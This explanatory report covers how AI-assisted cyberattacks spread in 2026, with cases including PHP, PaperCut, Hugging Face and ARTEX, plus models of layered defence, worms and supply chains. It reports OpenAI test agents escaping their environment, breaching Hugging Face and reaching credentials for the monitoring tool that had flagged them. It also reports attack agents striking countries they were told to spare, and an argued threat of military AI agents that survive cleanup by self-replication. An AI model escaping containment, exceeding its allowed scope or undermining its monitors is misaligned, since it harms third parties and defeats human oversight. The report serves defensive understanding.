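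Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix right away. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took sites down, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). Australia's cybersecurity agency also took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. Some owners could filter out the known attacks instead. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, gave all its customers rules that blocked those attacks, as Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports. Such a filter can protect a server before anyone patches it, although it may miss a new form of the attack.

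### How much exploitation followed

On the day of the release, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said attackers had "broadly exploited" the flaws, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026). By the next day, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but security companies had confirmed no successful attacks, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026). About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

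The reports are consistent if the early ones mostly counted attempts. A traffic filter or decoy server records an attack whether or not it would have worked on a real website. In about a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws, the sender claimed to be doing defensive checks. The exploits that circulated before the patch did not work, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026). To succeed, an attacker had to make a request fail at a precise moment, which is harder on a busy website than in a demonstration.

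After the release, attackers ran commands on researcher Adel Karimi's decoy server, and a second expert confirmed it. On 23 October, more than 34 million PHP installations were still vulnerable. A reliable exploit could have reached many of them that week, so the outcome was mild in large part because the attack was difficult.

The later reports are better evidence about actual break-ins because investigators had had time to look, though they could still have missed some. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that he had seen nothing to suggest mass exploitation, but that "nobody can see the whole internet". According to Hacktron, AWS had also recorded an attempt on one of its decoys on 17 October, three days before the leak. If AWS identified the attempt correctly, someone was already trying the attack during the embargo.

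Most of the disruption that the public noticed came from precautions. A society can lose services for hours or days because of a flaw that attackers barely manage to exploit, since nobody can tell in time whether they will. Some uncertainty remained even after patching, because version numbers did not reliably show which servers were safe.

### PaperCut: 395 organisations in two days

A smaller case two months earlier involved far more confirmed breaches. PaperCut is a program that schools and companies use to manage printers. On 27 August 2026, its maker released emergency patches for two zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media (2026). But the largest known campaign against them began after the patches were released.

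GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors attacks on the internet, reconstructed that campaign. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, set up an empty workspace and downloaded the PaperCut announcement along with the program's old and new versions. AI agents compared the versions, wrote an exploit and tested it. Three hours and 55 minutes later, the attacker broke into a real server in Australia. If PaperCut's users patched at the rate in the first column of the table, about three-quarters of their servers were still vulnerable that day.

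The main wave started at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents, running on a DeepSeek model with OpenAI's Codex software, broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within an hour. By the following afternoon the attacker had access to at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The security company Blackpoint Cyber independently traced the same campaign in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*.

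The attacker gained full control of the internal network at 12 of these 395 organisations, about 3%. The other 383 were not necessarily better defended, because the attacker did not immediately follow up on every break-in. In the 12 cases, gaining full control took between five minutes and two hours and 24 minutes. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to someone else.

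The agents also attacked targets in countries they had been told to avoid. GreyNoise found victims in several of the 28 countries on the attacker's list, including China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. An attacker may therefore hit a country they meant to spare.

The number of exposed machines limits how far an attack can spread, but it doesn't reliably predict how many break-ins will occur. PHP had tens of millions of vulnerable installations and a handful of confirmed break-ins. The PaperCut attacker's early list of possible targets had about 1,000 addresses, and the campaign ended with hundreds of break-ins. The important difference was that the PaperCut attacker had a reliable exploit.

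Defenders also had four days between the PaperCut patch and the attacker's first exploit. An organisation that installed the patch in that time, rather than waiting until the following weekend, would have escaped this campaign.

### Why attackers ignore most flaws

Attackers have only ever used a small share of published flaws. A common estimate is about 1%, though it can count only detected attacks. VulnCheck found known attacks on two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, an even lower share. It concludes that AI-discovered flaws have not been as dangerous as warned.

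This is good evidence against treating every new flaw as an emergency. Many flaws are in software that few people use or give an intruder nothing of value, and a criminal can use one reliable exploit for months. But even a few exploited flaws can do severe harm. PaperCut accounts for only two entries on the list of exploited flaws, and one attacker used them to break into 395 organisations. The 442 flaws are also an unusual group, because Anthropic reported them privately so that maintainers could prepare patches first.

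Cheap exploit-writing removes one reason for the low share. VulnCheck counts 93,450 flaws published this year by early November. At $2,000 each, exploits for all of them would cost about $187 million, which is affordable for a large state but not for most gangs. Exploits for the most useful 1% would cost less than $2 million. The price will vary a lot from flaw to flaw.

Attackers still have to choose targets and use the access they gain, so AI probably won't raise the share of published flaws they exploit close to 100%. The PaperCut attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers, but had taken full control of only 12 networks when GreyNoise last observed the campaign. The growing number of published flaws may matter more. If that number doubles and attackers still exploit 1%, defenders face twice as many exploited flaws.

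A low share of exploited flaws also helps defenders only if they know which flaws attackers will choose. Many organisations first patch the flaws that attackers are already using. That would have worked for PaperCut, whose maker warned of attacks days before the main wave. It fails if the main wave is the first attack anyone notices, and a four-hour exploit makes that more likely.

### Who patches last

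In the third column of the table, a tenth of the servers never get a patch. A much larger share of PHP installations was at risk of this. Nearly 73% ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). The project published source code fixes for some of these versions, but owners had to build PHP from that code or find a company to do it. A bakery with a website on a rented server had to wait for its hosting provider to install the fix.

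Small organisations often patch late because nobody has the job of patching. A school's only technician has to update the printer software while also fixing laptops and resetting passwords. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 servers in the PaperCut campaign. GreyNoise attributes that share to PaperCut's customer base, so it doesn't show that schools patch more slowly than others. But the attacker took over some victims' networks through flaws that had been public since 2021 and that those victims still hadn't patched five years later.

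Teams that write patches can also be short of staff. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Since July the project has published 15 security flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT. Handling these reports takes time away from repairs, so AI tools that produce many of them can leave flaws unpatched for longer, even when everyone involved wants to help.

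Further obstacles delay patches for industrial devices. The freezer controller might use PHP for its login page without the supermarket knowing. The manufacturer has to get the PHP patch, build it into new software for the controller, and test that the freezers still stay cold. If each contractor can then update two of their 20 stores a week on top of normal repairs, the work takes ten weeks. In the meantime, the supermarket can disconnect the controllers from the internet, but it then has to send someone out whenever a freezer needs adjusting.

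A manufacturer that has closed down will never release a fix for its devices. Hal Pomeranz, an expert in computer forensics, said of the PHP flaws that many installations inside other devices "will never be patched". Anthropic's new deadlines partly allow for such equipment, since the company will agree a separate schedule with the makers of software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. This gives a manufacturer more time before Anthropic publishes the flaw, but it does not delay an attacker who finds it independently.

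## How far an intruder gets inside one organisation

Suppose an attacker breaks into a supermarket chain through an unpatched program on an office computer and wants to thaw the food. The attacker still has to find the freezer controllers, reach them from the office network, log in and raise the temperature before anyone notices. Many intruders never get that far, or never try. The PaperCut attacker, for example, took full control at only 12 of 395 organisations.

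### One success or every layer

People who work in security often say that an attacker needs only one success, and also that an attacker must get past every layer of defence. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University includes both sayings in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, which collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Both can be true, because an attacker who tries 1,000 routes needs only one to work, but a route works only if every step along it does.

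Each saying has exceptions. Some systems have hardly any layers of defence. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read other people's private information from web servers that ordinary users could already access directly. A freezer controller that accepts a blank username over the internet is just as exposed. And one success is not always enough for an attacker. A spy who wants to stay in a network for a year may have to break in again each time the defenders find and remove the intrusion. Failed attempts can also hurt attackers by revealing their methods.

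### Layers and attempts

Here *p* is now the chance of passing a single layer, *k* is the number of layers and *n* is the number of attempts. If the layers are independent, one attempt passes all of them with probability *p*^*k*. If the attempts are independent too, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*. The table uses a *p* of 10%.

| Layers | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts | 1,000 attempts, plus a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
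|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | almost 100% | 64% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 63% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each layer of defence, three extra layers cancel out a thousandfold increase in attempts. Defenders can therefore keep up with attackers who use AI to try more often, but they would find it harder to keep up with attackers who get better at each step. If AI raised the chance of passing a layer to 50%, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get through six layers, and the defender would need 20 layers to bring the risk back to 0.1%.

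The attempts also have to differ, because a firewall that blocks an attack once will usually block 999 exact copies of it. AI could make each attempt different, and then *n* really would be 1,000.

The last column drops the assumption that the layers are independent. The supermarket chain might manage all six of its layers through one program, so that a flaw in that program opens them all. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which supposedly separate defences fail from one shared cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a flaw exists and the attacker finds it. The total risk is then 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*), which stays above 1% however many layers the chain adds. Going from six layers to nine lowers the risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Keeping six layers but cutting the chance of a shared flaw to 0.1% lowers it to 0.2%.

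### Attackers who learn

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, examines what happens when AI makes every attempt different. Its simplest model uses the same formula, without the shared flaw, and treats the layers as a *blockade* in which at least one has to hold. Ten poor layers, each failing 43% of the time, keep the chance of a breach at about one in 1,000 against five attempts. By the same formula, 17 more such layers would keep it there against five million attempts.

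In a *delay* strategy, each layer only has to slow the intruder, not stop them, while staff look for signs of a break-in. Suppose each layer takes two hours to pass, and staff need two hours on average to find an intruder. If the detection rate is constant, the chance of passing one layer unnoticed is 37%, and the chance of passing six is 0.25%. If AI cuts the intruder's time per layer to 12 minutes and the staff get no faster, the chance of passing all six rises to 55%. If AI also makes the staff ten times faster, the chance falls back to 0.25%, although the attacker can now make about ten times as many attempts in the same time.

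Lohn finds it hard to predict whether intruders or defenders will speed up more. Network scans and file transfers already run at machine speed, and many intruders move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also impose delays, such as a lockout after several wrong passwords.

In Lohn's last model, once an attacker has broken a layer, it stays broken for that attacker. If staff notice the attacker, they repair every layer and the attacker has to start again. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and staff have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Lohn puts the chance that even one attacker gets through at less than 5%.

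That figure is far too low if luck plays a part. Lohn's formula gives every attacker the average number of attempts, but among 100,000 attackers some will need far fewer. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 5% chance of alerting the staff, so an attacker has roughly a 50% chance of breaking each layer before being detected. The chance of getting through 15 layers this way is about 1 in 33,000. On average, about three of the 100,000 attackers would succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. It takes 21 layers to bring that chance below 5%.

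Lohn's main conclusion survives this correction, because each extra layer halves the number of attackers who get through, which offsets a doubling of attackers. But the conclusion depends on the layers being independent, and the model leaves out flaws that layers have in common. The model also assumes that attackers do not tell each other what they have learned. In one respect, however, the model is too pessimistic, because it leaves out the other attackers whom staff stop when they fix a flaw that one attacker used and the others relied on.

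### What each barrier stops

Suppose the attacker now controls a bookkeeper's computer at the supermarket chain's head office. Four kinds of barrier could keep the food frozen.

*Network separation* means that computers can exchange messages only where the work requires it. If the bookkeeper's computer has no connection to the freezer controllers, the attacker cannot use it to send them commands, even with the right password. The attacker would first have to take over a machine that can reach the controllers, such as an engineer's laptop. Defenders have an advantage here because they decide which connections exist, but they do not always know about all of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* quotes Rob Joyce, who led the offensive hacking team of the US National Security Agency, as saying that the team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed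 and secured it.

*Limited privileges* restrict what each account can do. An engineer's account might be able to set freezer temperatures between −25 and −15 degrees in 20 stores, and nothing else. A thief with that engineer's password could waste electricity but could not thaw the food. However, someone who takes over an administrator's account could remove the limit.

*Detection* gives staff a chance to stop an intruder. Defenders can record almost anything that happens on their own network, but then they have a lot to check. If the chain logs ten million events a day and its software wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff get 100 false alarms every day. AI could check most of these, and Lohn points out that defenders could then use more sensitive alarms. But intruders may find ways to deceive the AI.

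*Isolation* means disconnecting a machine or blocking an account that staff suspect. It stops the intruder from going further, but the chain also loses whatever the machine was doing. An attacker can also cause harm by tricking an automatic system into disconnecting healthy machines. A milder option is to delay dangerous commands, for example by requiring a second person to approve any defrost that affects more than ten stores. A single stolen password would then not be enough to trigger one.

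These barriers often share a weakness. If one administrator's account controls the network connections, the privileges and the alarms, an attacker who takes it over can defeat all of them.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far AI models can get through simulated company networks without human help. Its results from April to December 2026 show rapid progress.

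| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
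| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to get through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI noted that the simulated networks in the early tests had no active defenders and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts, which made the tests easier.

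Zero Energy is a network that AISI built with separate sections for office work, administration and research. To solve it, a model had to gain an administrator's control of the research section. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the network's designers planted no route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to solve it, and GPT-6 Astra about 43. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

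Several conditions made the attack easier for the models. Zero Energy had no security team, only automatic protection on its machines, and the models ran without the usual safeguards meant to keep them from hacking. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though still without a login.

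Other conditions made the task harder than a real attack might be. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the models had no internet access. The network also had no real users to deceive and little of the outdated software that real companies accumulate. AISI also thinks better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

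Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78%. If Zero Energy had six independent layers, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to pass each one about 96% of the time to reach even that rate. It didn't have to pass each layer on the first try, because nobody removed it and it could keep trying for hours. If nobody catches the intruder, Lohn's layers only delay a patient attacker, however many there are.

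The results are therefore weak evidence about networks with a good security team, which would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run and disconnect the intruder. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

But many organisations have nobody watching their network overnight, and for them the test is more realistic. Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Help Net Security reports that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027. Cost would not deter attackers much, since 1,000 runs at $168 each come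 to $168,000.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company did have working detection. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes an investigation by the research institute METR, which found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. The agents belonged to OpenAI and had broken out of the environment where it was testing their hacking skills.

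The agents collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of Hugging Face's internal servers over a weekend, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's later technical report found that they had run their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live services and taken complete control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private collections of code.

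Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise and raised the alarm after connecting several signals. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried commercial AI models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of attack commands, so they switched to a freely available model on the company's own computers. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had given the intruding agents more time.

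On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI warned of suspicious activity by the agents, but the staff on call let the test continue. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Between those dates, on 19 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm in June.

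The known harm at Hugging Face was organisational. It was small compared with the access the agents had, and far below any of the thresholds for a catastrophe. The company rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the exposed credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. When it published its account, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data.

The agents' goals probably explain part of this outcome. According to OpenAI, they were trying to complete their hacking tests, so they had little reason to destroy anything. The incident is therefore good evidence that a company can detect and remove such an intruder, but weaker evidence that it can do so before a saboteur causes damage. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its platform. A saboteur with enough access might have tried to alter them, and anyone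 who downloaded an altered model could have spread the damage to their own organisation.

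## How one flaw reaches many organisations at once

Suppose 5,000 supermarkets owned by different companies all use the same freezer controller, which accepts a blank username. An attacker could use that flaw to log in to each store's controller in turn. They could also break into the manufacturer and send every controller a harmful update, or write a program that gets into one controller and copies itself to the others. Different factors limit how far each attack can spread.

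### The same software everywhere

When many organisations run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit every vulnerable copy they can reach before its owner patches it. Log4j, a component that many programs use to record events, had such a flaw. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) reports that it affected hundreds of millions of devices. Patching was slow partly because Log4j was built into other products, and many owners did not know they had it.

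Healey also cites simulations in which cascading failures became far more likely once 43% of machines shared an exploitable flaw. But a large share isn't enough by itself. There were few confirmed break-ins through PHP, even though it is widely used.

Patches, traffic filters and differences in how owners set up their systems reduce the number of organisations an attacker can reach through one flaw. A supermarket that keeps its controllers off the internet has the same flaw as other supermarkets, but an outsider can't exploit it directly.

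### Suppliers with access to their customers

Customers install their suppliers' updates and often let suppliers log in to their systems. An attacker who takes over a supplier may therefore be able to get into customers' systems without a flaw in the customers' own software. How far the attack spreads depends on how many customers the supplier has and what each of them allows the supplier to do.

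In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. Healey notes that this could be counted as one campaign, as active intrusions into 110 organisations, or as latent intrusions into 18,000. The spies broke into only 0.6% of the organisations they could have entered, but a saboteur might have tried to damage all 18,000.

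A flaw reaches many more organisations when a supplier's customers are suppliers themselves. In 2021 a ransomware gang attacked users of a remote management tool made by Kaseya. It compromised 60 direct customers and then about 1,500 businesses further down the supply chain, according to The Record.

Customers can limit the damage by restricting a supplier's access. A supermarket might let the manufacturer of its freezers read their temperatures but not change them. But few customers can inspect every update, so they also depend on the supplier to take precautions, such as sending updates to a few customers first and cancelling stolen credentials.

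### Programs that copy themselves

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled a self-copying program, or worm, that picks its targets at random. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, *t* the time, and *K* the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per unit of time at the start. Then

d*a*/d*t* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

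Growth is proportional to *a* because every infected machine infects others. The factor 1 − *a* slows it down, because more and more attempts hit machines that already have the worm. The solution is the logistic curve

*a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))

where *T* is the moment when half the machines are infected. Early on, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.693/*K* units of time. The table shows what happens when a worm starts on one of a million vulnerable machines.

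| Machines infected | Doubling every ten seconds | Doubling every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 min 40 s | 9 h 58 min |
| 100,000 | 2 min 48 s | 16 h 46 min |
| 500,000 | 3 min 19 s | 19 h 56 min |
| 900,000 | 3 min 51 s | 23 h 6 min |

If defenders notice the worm when it has infected 1,000 machines, they have 68 seconds in the fast case and almost seven hours in the slow one to stop it before it reaches 100,000. They could also disconnect infected machines one by one. The outbreak dies out if each machine infects fewer than one other on average before it goes offline, which means disconnecting machines within an average of 14 seconds in the fast case and 87 minutes in the slow one. Well-organised people can manage the slow case, but only automatic defences could stop the fast one.

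In the model, nobody patches during the outbreak and every machine can contact every other. In practice, some owners do patch, which also protects those who don't, because more of the worm's attempts fail. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, had a *K* of about 1.8 per hour at first, but only about 0.7 when it became active again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between the two outbreaks.

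An attacker can also speed up the start by preparing a list of targets. In the fast case, a worm that began on 10,000 of the million machines would infect half the million in 66 seconds instead of 199.

### How fast Slammer spread

The ten-second case is close to a real event, the spread of the Slammer worm, which began on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the previous year.

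With that doubling time, the logistic model predicts 90% infection after about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. The real worm slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic jammed the networks it was using.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a channel that few important services needed. If a worm used ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could do more harm than the worm.

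Slammer caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures through congestion and the loss of database servers, even though it carried no instructions to damage anything. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far more severe if the worm had been destructive or had used a more widespread flaw.

Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had also worked on the Slammer study, estimated in 2004 that a "worst-case worm" attacking commonly used Windows services in the United States could cause $50 billion of damage (Bekker, 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*). That was about 0.4% of the country's annual output at the time. It is half of the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues require for a catastrophe, and well short of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI requires. However, the calculation was crude, and societies have become much more dependent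 on computers since then.

### An attack and an accident

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 entered companies through a software supplier and then spread as a worm. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, put the worm into an update of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The worm spread inside a company's network through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could infect patched machines too. It then made the machines' data unreadable.

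NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). There is no agreed count of the machines affected. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says that Maersk came to a halt for a week. NotPetya started at organisations that used the Ukrainian program and spread mainly through internal networks and the links between them. Unlike Slammer, it did not search the whole internet for targets, so it never reached most unpatched Windows machines.

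The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike, which makes software that protects computers against intruders, sent its Windows customers a faulty update that crashed their machines. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

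CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that were switched off or offline during that time. The update could not copy itself, so it never spread beyond CrowdStrike's own customers. But many of the affected machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and someone had to repair them by hand. About 97% were working again after six days.

The CrowdStrike accident shows that a failure can reach millions of machines without an attacker. The damage was easier to undo because it was unintentional. The update had not erased files, and CrowdStrike quickly published repair instructions. An attacker who took over a similar update system could reach as many machines and destroy their data, as NotPetya did. They would have to get past the supplier's defences and do the damage before the supplier noticed.

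### A worm that adapts to each target

Slammer used a single flaw, so one patch was enough to stop it. Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses an AI model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. In seven days without human help, the worm gained full control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20.

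The worm used an unmodified AI model from 2025 that anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor. More than half of its attempts to exploit a flaw failed, mostly because the model wrote faulty code, but the worm made up for this by trying again from other infected machines. When given published information about three flaws that became public after the model's training, it exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts.

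The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could contact every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. In most runs, the researchers also supplied computing power for the worm's model from a shared pool. In separate tests, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to set up its own model on a machine it had taken over.

The worm was also slow, because it needed hundreds of calls to the AI model for each target. It took about five days to reach half the network. In the logistic model, that corresponds to a doubling time of one day, and the worm would need 20 days to reach half of a network of one million machines. Even 20 days may be an underestimate, since the number of infections grew roughly linearly at first instead of doubling.

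This worm could enter one machine through an old flaw and the next through a weak password, so no single patch would stop it, even though twenty days would be long enough to distribute one. The researchers expect the worm to become faster as models improve.

An attacker could combine speed and intelligence by using AI before the release. The AI could find a flaw and write a small, fixed program like Slammer, which was only 376 bytes long and needed no AI on the machines it infected. Such a worm would spread fast, but defenders could again stop it with one patch if they had time.

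### Hundreds of separate break-ins

AI agents can also attack many organisations without a worm or a shared flaw. In autumn 2026, a criminal used them to hack more than 100 companies, giving them fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, according to the Reuters report *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, carried by NDTV. The agents tried more than 1,200 websites and got into about one in 12, typically after 23 hours of work. The AI use cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in.

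A year earlier, the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude had about 30 targets and succeeded against a "small number" of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. The later campaign was clearly larger, but the two had different aims, so their success rates are hard to compare.

The known harm in 2026 was modest. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hackers had reached only a separate site with product support information, and the tractor maker Deere had no sign that they had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data they had taken. A hundred break-ins at shop websites do less damage to a society than one break-in at a supplier that all the shops rely on.

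A second campaign that autumn did reach a supplier, ConnectWise, which makes software that IT companies use to manage their clients' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. The group used ARTEX, a freely available tool that directs AI agents through an attack. It targeted hundreds of organisations and often gained privileged access in less than three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026).

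Customers of ConnectWise's backup service had given it access to their Microsoft accounts. The agents used the service's stolen credentials to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. Microsoft confirmed further activity in several of them, including changes that would let the intruders return.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that most of the group's attempts failed. In one part of the campaign, the agents tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. They made more than 151,000 attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, and never got in. The agents' speed mattered much less than the access customers had already given their supplier.

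ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October, found the stolen credentials two days later, and then took several services offline. It was still restoring them on 25 October. The existing backups showed no sign of damage, but customers could not use the service normally for more than a week.

Other groups soon adopted the same tool, ARTEX. By late November, Chinese and North Korean state groups were using it and researchers had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). ARTEX uses no new attack methods, so existing defences still work against it, but its users can easily change how their traffic looks to get past simple filters.

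### Agents that survive discovery

Defenders normally end an intrusion by finding and cleaning the infected machines. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this could fail against autonomous agents built by armed forces. They define a catastrophe as an event with enormous losses, and place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of that range.

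Dubber and Lazar argue that governments want the power that comes from threatening to cut off an enemy's electricity, fuel or water. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. They expect competition to push states into using such agents before testing them properly, which makes states more likely to lose control of one.

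Unlike an out-of-control drone, which eventually runs out of fuel, a software agent could copy itself to machines in many countries. It could also split its AI model into parts, run them on different machines and keep spare copies of each part. If defenders cleaned some of the machines, the rest could replace the lost parts. Defenders would have to find every fragment, and they could never be sure they had found them all.

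Dubber and Lazar had no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They concede that a model spread over distant machines would be slow, because its parts must constantly exchange data over unreliable connections. They think a well-funded state could probably solve this engineering problem within a few years.

One objection is that defenders would notice such large programs moving. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes out of companies without anyone noticing in time. However, a thief has to copy the data only once, while a model split into parts would send data between them whenever it was working, which gives defenders many more chances to detect it. The model could hide by staying inactive, but it would do no harm then.

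An agent that survives somewhere on the internet may still be unable to cause a disaster. If it is hidden on thousands of office computers, for example, it cannot stop a water pump it cannot reach. Dubber and Lazar recommend separating vital networks and keeping manual controls, and both would help even if nobody ever removed the last copy of the agent. Their argument gives more reason to expect long and expensive clean-ups than to expect a catastrophe.

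### What could keep the reach small

Varied software limits both accidents and attacks. If the 5,000 supermarkets bought equal numbers of controllers from ten manufacturers, a flaw in one product would affect 500 stores. A worm that picked its targets at random would find victims a tenth as often, so a doubling time of one hour would become ten hours.

AI weakens this protection, because an attacker can afford to develop a separate attack for each product. Claroty's researchers spent $6 on AI to build their refrigerator exploits, and at that rate attacking ten products would cost $60. Variety also does little against the worm Saxe imagines, which spreads by deceiving people. But variety still protects fully against accidents like CrowdStrike's, since a faulty update can't adapt to another company's software.

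Large cloud providers can block an attack for many organisations at once, as Cloudflare did with its PHP filters. This works only if the attack spreads slowly enough for someone to write a filter. It also means relying on a few companies, whose own mistakes can affect all their customers.

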